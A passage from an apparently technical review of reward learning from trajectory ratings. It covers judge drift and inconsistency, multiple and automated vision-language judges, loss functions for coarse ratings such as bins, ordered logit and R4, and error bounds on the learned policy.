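People gave more weight to duration when they had to make a decision or had a standard to compare with. The difference was largest between the plain rating and the choice. In another experiment, people who had to estimate how long each sound lasted gave duration more weight in their overall evaluation. For trajectories, this suggests asking the judge how long the attempt took, showing a reference trajectory with its score, and then asking what it would be worth to avoid a repeat.

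The judge could also score short pieces of behaviour, and a program could add up the scores. Earlier results gave little statistical reason to do this, but they assumed that the judge's totals were correct apart from random noise. The zero point matters more with pieces because each one has its own offset. If the pieces are equally long, an unknown offset is indistinguishable from a constant reward per step. Zero therefore needs a fixed meaning, such as "no better or worse than if this stretch had not happened".

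Another option is to fit a reward that can depend on what happened earlier in the trajectory, using only a label for the whole trajectory. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) did this in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. On a range of tasks, their models reconstructed the reward accurately and trained policies that performed well. This is the right remedy when history really matters, as when dropping a cup is worse after the robot has filled it. But if the judge merely remembers the ending best, such a model will learn that bias too. One way to tell these cases apart is to pause the recording before the extra stretch and ask the judge whether they would rather the attempt stopped there. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep a hand in the cold water.

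### Drift, fatigue and inconsistency

A judge's standards can change during a session. Suppose the judge scores the three walks from longest to shortest (6, 4 and 2 steps) and becomes 2 points stricter after each one. The offset falls from 10 to 8 to 6, so all three walks get a score of 4, and regression with an intercept gives a penalty of 0 per step. In the opposite order, the scores are 8, 4 and 0, and the fitted penalty is 2 per step, twice the true penalty.

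Attempts come in the first order if the judge scores them as the learner improves. They start out long and clumsy and become short, but if the judge's standards rise at the same rate, the scores show no improvement.

Repeating a trajectory reveals the drift. If the judge sees the six-step walk again in fourth place, they give it −2 instead of 4. The score has fallen by 6 over three places, or 2 per place, and adding this back changes the original three scores to 4, 6 and 8. In practice the scores are noisy, so estimating the drift takes several repeats spread across the session. The regression can then include a column giving each trajectory's place in the order. Shuffling the trajectories beforehand keeps that column from correlating with length or quality. If the learner is still producing new trajectories, the judge can rescore a few old ones in each batch.

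Scoring the same trajectory twice also measures how inconsistent the judge is. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people often give different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, but this could mean that they care about something the return leaves out. That can't explain different scores for the same trajectory. Once any drift is removed, half the average squared difference between the first and second scores estimates the variance of the judge's noise.

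*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests thresholds for how consistently people rate language models' answers. On a 100-point scale, two scores from the same person for the same item are consistent if they differ by at most 15 points, marginal up to 30 and inconsistent beyond that. On a five-point scale, a difference of 1 is consistent and 3 is inconsistent. These cut-offs are rules of thumb. If a judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 29% of repeat scores will differ by more than 15 points and 3% by more than 30, so one large difference is weak evidence that the judge is unreliable.

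The paper's preferred method is to set the threshold from data. Someone picks items whose quality is obvious, has attentive judges score them repeatedly, and sets the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference. Obvious cases also help catch a judge who has stopped paying attention. Other signs of fatigue are repeat scores that disagree more towards the end of a session, scores that cluster around one number, and less and less time spent on each item. Shorter sessions are the obvious remedy. If the scores have already been collected, the regression can give later ones less weight, in inverse proportion to their estimated variance.

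Averaging several scores for each trajectory reduces random error. In *Baby Bear* (2024), people scored product reviews, and their scores gradually came closer to a separate ranking of the reviews as the number of scores per review increased. A finer scale is less likely to help. *What Is Missing* (2026) cites research finding that people repeat their scores less reliably when a scale has more than ten categories.

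Anchors, which are trajectories with agreed scores, can prevent some drift. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), judges scored robots' attempts from 0 to 10. The scoring screen showed the most relevant earlier trajectories next to each new one, and judges could correct their earlier scores. A program gave the scores in the main experiments, so those experiments don't show how much anchors help people. Anchors chosen from the judge's own earlier scores can drift along with the judge, so it is safer to keep a few fixed ones from the first day.

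### Several judges

Using several judges saves time, but can introduce a bias that no single judge has. Suppose one judge adds 10 to every return and scores the walks of 2 and 4 steps at 8 and 6. A more lenient judge adds 20 and scores walks of 6 and 8 steps at 14 and 12. Each judge correctly takes off a point per step. But regression on all four scores with a single intercept gives +1 per step, because the lenient judge happened to get the longer walks. Fitting a separate intercept for each judge gives the correct value of −1.

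Each intercept is one more unknown, so every judge has to score at least two different trajectories to contribute anything. When judges' intercepts differ, one judge's scores are mostly above the pooled prediction and another's are mostly below it. Assigning trajectories to judges at random makes it less likely that differences between judges will be mistaken for differences between trajectories. It also helps if all judges score a few of the same trajectories. If two judges differ by 3 points on all of these, separate intercepts are enough. If they differ by 1 point on the bad ones and 6 on the good ones, one judge is using a wider range, and the model also needs a scale factor for each judge.

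Wang and Shah (2018) warn in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that shifting and stretching each judge's scores onto a common scale often fails. People's scales differ in more complicated ways than that, and each judge may give too few scores to estimate even a shift and a stretch. The paper quotes John Langford, a programme chair of a machine learning conference in 2012, who tried to normalise reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

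Many researchers conclude that only the order of each judge's scores is worth keeping. Wang and Shah prove that this throws away information, even if the judges' scales are completely arbitrary, provided that each judge gives better items higher scores. In their simplest case there are two items and two judges, and each judge scores one item at random. The order within each judge's scores is then useless, because there is only one score. Always choosing the item with the higher score isn't reliable either, since one judge may always score higher than the other. They instead choose the higher-scoring item with probability

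½ (1 + g/(1 + g))

where g is the gap between the scores. For example, suppose the items' true qualities are 0.8 and 0.2, judge 1 reports the quality exactly, and judge 2 adds 1.

| Judge of the better item | Its score | Other item's score | Gap | Chance of choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 36% |
| Judge 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 81% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule is right 58% of the time. It does better than guessing because the gap is larger when the lenient judge has the better item. Wang and Shah prove that the rule beats guessing for any pair of increasing scales, and that no deterministic rule can guarantee this.

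The result is less useful for fitting a reward. Regression needs the sizes of the differences, but the rule recovers only an order, and the rule's advantage over guessing can be very small. When the judges are well calibrated, the rule also does worse than choosing the higher score. If both judges reported the exact quality, choosing the higher score would always be right, while the rule would be right 69% of the time. Wang and Shah exclude quick online tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings. The theorem is a reason to keep the numerical scores, but shared trajectories and separate intercepts are still the practical way to use them.

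### Automated judges

A model that takes video as input could score thousands of trajectories, a task that would tire a person. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 2,831 robot episodes. Each model scored each episode from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (all requirements met), and the paper compared these scores with labels that people had checked.

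The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was wrong by 0.69 points on average, and the worst model by 1.61. If the five labels were equally common, always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2. Lee and colleagues' model, RoboReward 8B, did slightly better than GPT-5 mini, at 0.67. Newer systems have since replaced the general-purpose models tested here, so these figures don't show how well the best current models would do.

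Another experiment trained a real robot arm on two tasks with different judges. The human judge only marked success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The last two columns show how often the robot succeeded in 20 trials.

| Judge | Average scoring error | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |
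| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |

The model with the smaller error trained the better robot on both tasks. Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance in simulation, stronger than the relation Metz and colleagues found across several kinds of feedback. Robots trained with RoboReward succeeded 10 times on one task and 16 on the other, compared with 15 and 18 for those trained with the human judge. With 20 trials per task, these gaps could be due to chance.

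A model's average error doesn't reliably predict its error on a particular task. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by 0.40 points on one set of episodes and by 1.49 on another. The error also depends on the training data. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot hadn't followed, or by cutting a successful video short. Without these examples, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

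Models can also give high scores to episodes that fail the task. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to put an onion in a pot but left it on the table and put an egg on the pot. The correct score was 1. Two versions of RoboReward gave it 4 and 5, and two untuned models gave it 5, apparently because the scene looked roughly right. The paper's own model gave the correct score. This is one hand-picked case, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

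Average error doesn't distinguish harmful scoring mistakes from harmless ones. A judge who scores every episode 1 point too high has an average error of 1, and an intercept removes it entirely. A judge who scores three-quarters of episodes correctly but gives the rest a 5 when they deserve a 1 also has an average error of 1. A reward function learned from that judge's scores would reward whatever the failed attempts have in common.

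Some automated scores are not meant to be sums. Lee and colleagues' scale depends only on the final state, so a robot that breaks a glass but finishes perfectly gets a 5. Giving the reward at the end is reasonable for scores like these, because trajectories that finish in the same state should get the same score. *Large Reward Models* (2026) scores an episode by averaging the three highest progress estimates that a model gives for sampled frames, which is closer to a peak rule. If a robot stacks a can on a cube and then knocks the can off, the fall may not lower its score at all. This would matter a great deal for a regression on accrued features, but it matters less in the paper, which uses the scores to choose recordings for the robot to imitate and cuts some of them off soon after the peak.

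Rewards fitted to a model's ratings can still look sensible along expert trajectories. When *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) plotted such rewards for simulated tasks, they rose more steadily with progress than rewards from a rival method. However, expert trajectories contain no failures like the one with the onion.

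A person should therefore score a sample of the same trajectories, including many that the model rated highly, since failures with inflated scores will be among those. *What Is Missing* has the judge first write down what an answer lacks, then derives the score from that critique. This makes checking easier because a person can read the critique and see what the judge overlooked.

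## Fitting a reward to coarse ratings

Many judges would rather call an attempt bad, neutral or good than give it a score out of 100. These labels put the attempts in order, but they don't show how much better a good attempt is than a neutral one. Often nobody knows the right features either, so a neural network usually computes the reward r̂(s, a) directly from the state and action. The predicted return Ĝ of a trajectory is still the discounted sum of its rewards, but unlike in linear least squares, no formula gives the best parameters in one step. Instead, the designer chooses a loss, which measures how badly the predicted returns fit the ratings, and lowers it by gradient descent, making many small changes to the network's parameters. The loss can treat the ratings as numbers, as bins on the scale of returns, or only as an order.

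### Ratings as numbers

The simplest approach is to code bad, neutral and good as 0, 1 and 2 and fit a reward to these numbers by regression, which assumes that the classes are evenly spaced. Suppose a judge rates the earlier walks A, C and B as good, neutral and bad. Their true returns are 5, −2 and −7, so the gaps are 7 and 5, but the codes make both gaps 1. With a linear reward and an intercept, the fit gives weights of 0 for road and −1 for mud, where the true weights are 2 and −3. The fitted reward penalises mud, but it gives a walk of 8 road squares (true return 16) the same score as a walk of 4 (true return 8). Codes of 0, 5 and 12 would have given the right weights, but choosing them requires knowing the true returns.

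Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, use a different spacing. If y is the class, counting from 0 for the worst, the target for the predicted return is

log(1 + α Σ y)

where the sum adds y once for every step and α is 0.5. For a 50-step trajectory, the targets for classes 0 to 3 are 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33. The step from the worst class to the next is therefore worth almost five times as much as the step after it. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable when most early ratings are low, so there is no particular reason to expect a judge's classes to have this spacing.

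They combine the regression loss L_reg with a classification loss L_cls, which measures how well the network predicts the judge's class:

L = L_cls/(2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L_reg/(2λ₂²) + log λ₂

The program learns λ₁ and λ₂ along with the network. For any given losses, the best value of λ₁² is L_cls and the best value of λ₂² is L_reg. Substituting these values reduces the combined loss to half the logarithm of L_cls × L_reg, plus a constant. A 10% reduction in either loss therefore lowers the combined loss by the same amount, which is convenient because the two losses have different units.

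On six simulated control tasks with 2 to 6 classes, the joint loss consistently beat the classification loss that White and colleagues had used. It also usually beat regression alone, though regression alone or fixed equal weights did slightly better in a few cases. With a suitable number of classes, agents trained with the joint loss even beat an agent trained on the true reward, but choosing that number after seeing the results overstates the method's performance. A program generated all the ratings from true returns, so the experiments don't test the logarithmic spacing on people.

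### Ratings as bins

White and colleagues found that participants gave ratings faster than comparisons. To learn from the ratings, they use a loss that divides the range of predicted returns into bins, one per rating class, and updates the bins as the network changes. This avoids assigning a number to each class.

1. Rescale the predicted returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled return x.
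2. Sort the trajectories by x and place the boundaries so that each bin contains as many trajectories as the judge put in that class.
3. Compute the probability of each class i from its boundaries B_i and B_{i+1}:

   Q(i) = exp(−β(x − B_i)(x − B_{i+1})) / Σ_j exp(−β(x − B_j)(x − B_{j+1}))

4. Add up −log Q for the classes that the judge actually gave.

For example, suppose the judge rates five of ten trajectories bad, three neutral and two good. The rescaled returns are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The first boundary falls halfway between the fifth and sixth, at 0.4, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.8. Each bin then holds the right number of trajectories, even if the network has put the wrong ones in it, and step 4 penalises those mistakes.

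The constant β sets how sharply the probabilities change with x. The probabilities for the trajectory at 0.6, in the middle of the neutral bin, are as follows.

| β | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8% | 96.6% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 31% | 37% | 32% |

The lowest class is most probable at 0 and the highest at 1, although White and colleagues state that each class is most probable at the middle of its bin. Every exponent contains the same term, −βx², which cancels when the formula divides by the sum. This leaves each exponent as a straight line in x with slope β(B_i + B_{i+1}), which is smallest for the lowest class and largest for the highest. In the example, the neutral class peaks at 0.58 when β is 30, but at 0.78 when β is 1.

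Either way, the loss draws all trajectories in a class towards the same return. This is a drawback if the judge rates both adequate and excellent attempts "good". The rescaling can also be a problem, because one extreme prediction squeezes the others into a small part of the range.

In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tuned this method with simulated ratings. They recommend a β of about 1, which gave the best average result in four of six combinations of task and number of classes. In one of those four, the margin was only 478 to 474, with errors of about 138 on each. A β of 1 also makes the class probabilities very flat, so in the example even the trajectory with the highest return has only a 41% probability of being good.

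They also tried replacing the product in the formula with the squared distance from the middle of the bin. The same cancellation applies and the slopes are identical, so the two formulas agree exactly when all bins are equally wide. When the widths differ, the new formula no longer changes its prediction at the bin boundaries. In the example, it switches from neutral to good at 0.75 instead of 0.8. The new formula was more stable overall when Rose and colleagues varied the strictness of the simulated judge, but they tested this on one task with five runs.

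Their final settings, which include a different optimiser and activation function, did better than the original ones on all three tasks. However, they chose these settings using the same tasks, and they describe the work as still in progress.

### Uneven classes and wrong labels

Early in training, almost every trajectory is bad. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, by Luu, Lee and colleagues, describes how this disrupts the loss. Some of the small training batches contain only bad trajectories, so the bad bin fills the whole range and these batches provide no information about the other classes. The network then tends to predict the most common class for every trajectory.

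Luu and colleagues include every class in each batch and give rare classes more weight. They also replace −log Q with the absolute error, which equals 2(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of the judge's class. This limits the damage from a wrong label. If q is 0.0001 because the judge made a mistake, −log q is 9.2, but the absolute error can't exceed 2. On simulated robot tasks with a vision-language model as the judge, each change helped, and the absolute error helped most.

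Another option is to learn the boundaries along with the reward. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use the ordered logit model, a standard statistical method for ordered classes. Applied to ratings of single trajectories, it gives

P(class i or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_i − Ĝ)))

where t_i is the threshold between class i and the next. If the thresholds are −4 and 2, walk C, with a return of −2, has an 86% probability of being neutral. Doubling the reward and the thresholds raises this to 98% without changing any decision. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that whenever a reward puts every example in the right class, scaling everything up lowers the loss further, so no finite solution is best. They therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds.

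They tested the model on pairs of language-model answers, for which annotators had graded which answer was better, and by how much, on a seven-level scale. It predicted the grade to within one level for 72.5% of new examples. Fitting thresholds afterwards to rewards trained in other ways gave at most 48.7%. When they shifted labels by one level, accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, because the thresholds could adjust to the shift. This suggests that learned thresholds would also correct for a judge who rates everything one class too strictly. Reward models trained with this method had the best RewardBench average in three of six combinations of base model and data set.

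### How many classes

More classes give the learner more information, but the benefit of each added class shrinks quickly. If the judge uses n classes equally often, two randomly chosen trajectories fall into different classes with a probability of about 1 − 1/n, which is 50% for two classes, 67% for three, 80% for five and 88% for eight. With more classes, the judge also has to make finer distinctions and probably makes more mistakes.

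White and colleagues' results fit this pattern. One of the researchers rated a simulated running robot using 2 to 8 rating classes, with three training runs for each number of classes. The robot learned better with 3 to 7 classes than with 2 or 8. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to attach a clear meaning to each of eight classes.

Simulated judges don't have that difficulty, but the results with them were mixed. On a walking task, performance improved with more classes, and five or six classes did better than comparisons. On a four-legged robot, two or three classes did better than comparisons, but larger numbers did worse. White and colleagues suspect that the decline occurred because they spaced the class limits evenly over the possible returns, which may leave some classes with hardly any trajectories.

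The best number of classes also depends on the task. Luu and colleagues tested their vision-language model with two, three and four classes on two tasks. Two classes worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the puck is either in or not, and three worked best for opening a drawer, which can be half open. A sensible starting point is therefore one class for each outcome that the judge can describe in words.

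### Ratings as an order

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, by Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, introduces a method, R4, that uses only the order of the classes. It draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return from 0 upwards, and compares the ranks with the classes:

loss = (1/n) Σ (rank − class)²

Suppose the three trajectories in a draw have classes 1, 2 and 0, and the network's predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The network has swapped the first and third, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Each draw has one trajectory per class, so when the order is correct, the ranks equal the classes and the loss is zero. R4 never compares two trajectories from the same class, so their returns can differ by any amount. Even so, if a judge sorts 300 trajectories into three equal classes, 30,000 of the 44,850 possible pairs have a known order.

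Gradient descent can't work with ordinary ranks, because a small change in a return usually leaves every rank the same. R4 uses the soft ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, developed. Their method divides the returns by a constant ε and finds the closest point among all weighted averages of the possible rankings. For two trajectories whose returns differ by g, the soft ranks are

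½ − g/(2ε) and ½ + g/(2ε)

with limits at 0 and 1. If ε is 1 and the returns differ by 0.5, the soft ranks are 0.25 and 0.75. Widening the gap moves them towards 0 and 1, so the network can learn from small changes.

Blondel and colleagues prove that soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns, and that they equal the ordinary ranks once neighbouring returns are at least ε apart. Beyond that point, the soft ranks stop changing. If a network trained with R4 puts two trajectories in the wrong order by a wide margin, the loss is therefore high but its gradient is zero, so training doesn't correct the order. This could happen with the swap in the example, since its ranks are whole numbers.

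Two features of R4's training should make this less likely. A penalty on large rewards keeps the returns closer together, and each update averages 64 draws, some of which will contain trajectories with similar returns. On a simulated double pendulum, 83% of runs with ε between 0.065 and 1 produced a successful policy.

### What the theorem proves

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's set of solutions is complete and minimal under three assumptions:

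- The judge has a hidden reward function and rates without error, and each class covers its own range of returns.
- The network can represent that reward function.
- The soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks.

The loss is then zero for exactly those rewards that rank every trajectory above all trajectories from lower classes. "Complete" means that every such reward, including the true one, has zero loss, and "minimal" means that no other reward does.

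To prove this, first suppose a reward orders the classes correctly. Then every draw has the right ranks and a loss of zero. Conversely, suppose the loss is zero for every draw. Any two trajectories from different classes appear together in some draw, so the reward must order each such pair correctly.

A second theorem replaces the third assumption with a limit on how far a soft rank may be from the ordinary one. With n classes, the limit is (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), or about 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. Near-ties break this condition because when three returns are almost equal, all three soft ranks are close to 1, while the ordinary ranks are 0, 1 and 2. A reward that orders the returns correctly but with tiny gaps between them therefore has a positive loss unless it is scaled up.

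By contrast, Kharyal and colleagues prove that White and colleagues' loss can exclude the true reward. Their proof relies on the mistaken claim that each class peaks at the middle of its bin, but the objection holds even when this is corrected, because the loss still pulls the returns in each class towards a single value.

The minimal set can still be very large. For example, ratings of good, neutral and bad for walks A, C and B still allow weights of 2 for road and 1 for mud, as noise-free comparisons of these walks did. The set is minimal only in the sense that no other loss could narrow it further using the same ratings and assumptions alone. More trajectories and more classes would shrink the set, but the theorem doesn't establish which member gradient descent will find or how good the resulting policy will be.

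Random mistakes by the judge need not ruin the result. Kharyal and colleagues show that, if one ignores the randomness of the draws, the loss pulls each rank towards the trajectory's average rating, so the order is correct as long as better classes get higher ratings on average. In a test on the double pendulum, they randomly moved a share of the labels to a neighbouring class. R4 with 80% of labels moved did about as well as White and colleagues' loss with 10% moved. A judge who consistently overrates a certain kind of failure would still distort the result.

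### How well R4 works

In the cleanest comparison with White and colleagues' loss, Kharyal and colleagues changed only the loss. They used fixed sets of trajectories with error-free simulated ratings, spread equally over the classes. They then trained a policy on each fitted reward and measured the policy's true return, with five runs per task.

| Task | Classes | Return, R4 | Return, White | p, final return | p, learning speed |
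|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (robot arm) | 4 | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah (running) | 6 | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 did better on both measures in every task, but only one of the two differences in each task was significant at the 5% level. In a separate test on Reacher, R4's performance stayed about the same as the number of classes changed, while the rival loss's performance varied.

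In a second set of experiments, a simulated judge rated new trajectories while the agent learned. These experiments also tested R4 against three methods that learn from comparisons. The table gives the average final returns.

| Task | R4 | White | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker-stand | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah-run | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped-walk | 501 | 438 | 142 |
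| Quadruped-run | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid-stand | 537 | 5 | 30 |

In these experiments, one comparison of two trajectories uses as much of the budget as one rating, so a judge who compares would watch twice as many trajectories for the same budget. But a comparison has only two possible answers, while the simulated judge rated without error on a scale of roughly 10 to 17 classes. Few people could rate so finely without error, so the experiments probably overstate the advantage of ratings.

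Kharyal and colleagues report that R4's final return was significantly higher than every rival's in four of the six tasks, but some of the p-values look too small. On Walker-walk, returns of 737 and 627 with standard deviations of 173 and 199 over five runs would give a p-value of about 0.4, but the reported value is 0.005, so the test seems to treat several measurements from the same run as independent. They also report significantly faster learning than all rivals in three tasks, but at their own corrected threshold, their p-values support this only for Humanoid-stand. The gaps on Humanoid-stand are large enough to be convincing without a significance test.

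A more accurate reward did not always produce a better policy. On Cheetah-run, one comparison method's reward ranked trajectories much more like the true reward than R4's did, with an alignment of 0.88 against 0.60 (1 is perfect). Yet its policy's final return was 464, compared with 748 for R4.

In a study with real ratings, eight people watched short clips of the robot arm or a hopping robot. Each person chose how many classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. They could add a lower class if they saw something worse than before, and skip clips they were unsure about. Kharyal and colleagues fitted rewards to 100 ratings per person and task.

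| Task | People | Return, R4 | Return, White | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

This is good evidence that R4 copes with personal scales and uneven classes, since some people put only one clip in a class. Participants also found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But most had a background in computing or AI, and the instructions largely specified how to order the clips. For the hopping robot, the order from worst to best was falling at once, standing briefly, hopping once and hopping several times. Judges without such guidance might be less consistent.

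### Choosing a treatment

Regression is the natural choice when the classes stand for known amounts, such as deliveries that are on time, ten minutes late or an hour late. If the amounts are unknown, it is worth fitting the reward twice, once with the classes coded 0, 1, 2 and once with 0, 1, 4, and training a policy on each reward. If the two policies behave alike, the spacing of the codes hardly matters and regression is good enough.

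If they behave differently, R4 avoids assuming how far apart the classes are. It is also the best-tested option for people who choose their own classes and use them unevenly. However, each draw includes every class, so a class with one trajectory has as much influence as a class with fifty. Merging rare classes with their neighbours is safer unless the judge is sure about them. When the policy has to make trade-offs, the order of the classes may not be enough, and a few numerical scores can supply the missing information.

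Bins are useful when someone needs the probability of each rating, for instance to find trajectories whose rating is uncertain and show them to the judge. Learned thresholds look like a better starting point than thresholds that depend on the current batch, but the evidence for them comes from work on language models.

R4's experiments used White and colleagues' original loss, without the balanced batches and absolute error that Luu and colleagues added, so R4's lead over the improved version may be smaller. None of these papers compares R4 with learned thresholds or with the joint regression loss. On a new task, one can fit a reward with each of several losses and check which reward best matches the order of held-out ratings. This check can't detect wrong spacing between classes, because the ratings give only the order of the classes.

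## How errors in the scores affect the learned policy

An error in a score does harm only if it leads the learner to a worse policy. Both 2016 papers prove limits on how much worse the policy can be. Burchfiel and colleagues allow any pattern of errors as long as no single error is too large. El Asri and colleagues assume that errors average to zero, and show that their effect on the policy then shrinks as the judge scores more trajectories.

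### A limit for errors of any kind

Burchfiel and colleagues define the scoring error δ as the largest gap between an expert's score and the true return, and the regression error ε as the largest gap between an expert's score and the score that the fitted reward predicts. The fitted return of every scored trajectory is therefore within δ + ε of its true return.

The learner also has to estimate the returns of unscored policies. Suppose a policy's feature expectations μ are a weighted sum of the rows of M, with non-negative weights that add up to α.

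1. The reward is linear, so the policy's true return is the same weighted sum of the scored trajectories' true returns.
2. Its fitted return is the same weighted sum of their fitted returns.
3. Each true return differs from its fitted return by at most δ + ε, so the two sums differ by at most α(δ + ε).

If several sets of weights produce μ, the one with the smallest total gives the tightest limit, and linear programming can find it.

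Let π* be the optimal policy for the true reward and π̂ the optimal policy for the fitted reward. Suppose α is at most 1 for both.

1. The fitted return of π* is at most δ + ε below its true return.
2. The fitted return of π̂ is at least as high as that of π*, because π̂ is optimal for the fitted reward.
3. The true return of π̂ is at most δ + ε below its fitted return.

The learned policy therefore loses at most 2(δ + ε) compared with the optimal one. For other values of α, the same steps give a bound of (α* + α̂)(δ + ε), where α* and α̂ are the values of α for π* and π̂.

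In the worked example with walks A, B and C, the judge's largest mistake was 0.5, so δ = 0.5. The worst fit was for walk C, with a score of −2.5 and a prediction of −2.02, so ε ≈ 0.48. The limit is 2(δ + ε), or about 1.95. If the walker has to choose one of these three walks, this limit guarantees that it chooses the best one, walk A. Walk A returns 5 and the runner-up returns −2, so any other choice would lower the return by at least 7, which is more than the limit allows.

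The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose two trajectories share no features and have true returns of 5 and 4.1, but the judge scores them 4.5 and 4.6, so each score is off by 0.5. The fit to the scores is exact, so ε is 0, but the learner picks the worse trajectory and loses 0.9, just under the limit of 1.

Minimising the largest gap instead of the sum of squares makes ε as small as possible. For the three walks, this lowers ε to 0.36 and the limit to 1.71. It also ensures that ε is no larger than δ, because the true weights already fit every score to within δ. The loss is then at most 4δ, which anyone who knows the judge's largest possible error can calculate before fitting. If the judge's only error is rounding scores to the nearest whole number, δ is 0.5 and the loss is at most 2.

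### When the guarantee applies

Burchfiel and colleagues state the 2(δ + ε) guarantee for when both policies' feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the rows of M. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the rows, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Requiring μ(π*) to be a weighted average of the rows is a strong condition for a method meant to learn from bad attempts. The optimal policy's return is then the same weighted average of the scored trajectories' true returns. An average can't exceed its largest value, so at least one scored trajectory must do as well as the optimal policy does on average.

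In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, no complete trajectory can beat the optimal policy, so the condition holds only if the judge has scored an optimal trajectory. Randomness makes the condition easier to meet. If the optimal policy returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, its expected return is 5, so a poor policy that gets 10 once meets the condition. Varied starting states also help, because a trajectory that starts in a good state can return more than the optimal policy's average over all starting states.

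If every scored trajectory falls short of the optimal policy, α* is greater than 1. The optimal return is a weighted sum of the scored returns, so if the best scored return is positive, the optimal return is at most α* times as large. If the best scored trajectory earns half the optimum, α* is at least 2, and if it earns a tenth, α* is at least 10. The guarantee therefore weakens as the best scored trajectory gets worse, because it is stated in terms of distance from the optimum. By contrast, the condition that Brown and colleagues proved for outperforming a demonstrator becomes easier to meet as the demonstrator gets worse.

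Sometimes no non-negative weights work. Walks A, B and C all contain mud, so no non-negative combination of them gives the clean route, which has 6 road squares and no mud. In a footnote, Burchfiel and colleagues solve this by adding the negative of each row and score to the data. The fit stays the same, but the weights can now be negative, and α becomes the sum of their absolute values. They say this is unnecessary when all features are positive, but the clean route is a counterexample, since its counts of road and mud are never negative.

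With negated rows, the clean route is 18/11 of walk A minus 6/11 of walk B, so α = 24/11 ≈ 2.18. The muddy route is 10/11 of walk A plus 4/11 of walk B, so α ≈ 1.27. Multiplying each route's α by δ + ε gives a margin of error for its fitted return.

| Route | Fitted return | α | Margin of error | Range for the true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12.7 | 2.18 | 2.13 | 10.5 to 14.8 |
| Muddy | 2.2 | 1.27 | 1.24 | 1.0 to 3.4 |

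The ranges don't overlap, so the clean route must be better, even though it lies outside the convex hull and its return is more than twice that of any scored walk. The general limit can therefore be useful when the hull condition isn't met.

Very bad trajectories can also be useful. Suppose the judge scores a walk with 12 road squares and 6 mud squares (return 6), and another with 6 mud squares and no road (return −18). Half of the first minus half of the second is exactly the clean route, so α is 1, although both walks return much less than the clean route's 12. With negated rows, some scored return must be at least as large as the optimum in absolute value, but that return can be negative.

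This advantage depends on knowing the judge's zero point. If the regression includes an intercept, every row has an extra entry of 1, so the weights must add up to 1. Their absolute values then add up to 1 only if none is negative. This brings back the original requirement, so some scored trajectory must do at least as well as the optimal policy.

Short recordings cause another problem, because μ(π) sums features over an infinite future, while each row of M stops when its trajectory does. Suppose each state has exactly one active feature, such as road or mud, with a value of 1. The entries of μ(π) then add up to 1/(1 − γ), and those of a T-step row add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). No average of the rows can reach the larger total, so α is at least 1/(1 − γᵀ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.54 for 10-step trajectories and 1.005 for 50-step ones. With γ = 0.99, it is 2.5 for 50-step trajectories.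 The gap disappears if the task ends, the recording continues to the end, and the final state has no features.

Burchfiel and colleagues write that everything in the bound except the judge's error is easy to calculate after fitting. That is true of ε and α̂, but α* depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown. When there are only two routes, one can calculate α for both, but a larger task has too many possible policies to check one by one.

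### A limit for random errors

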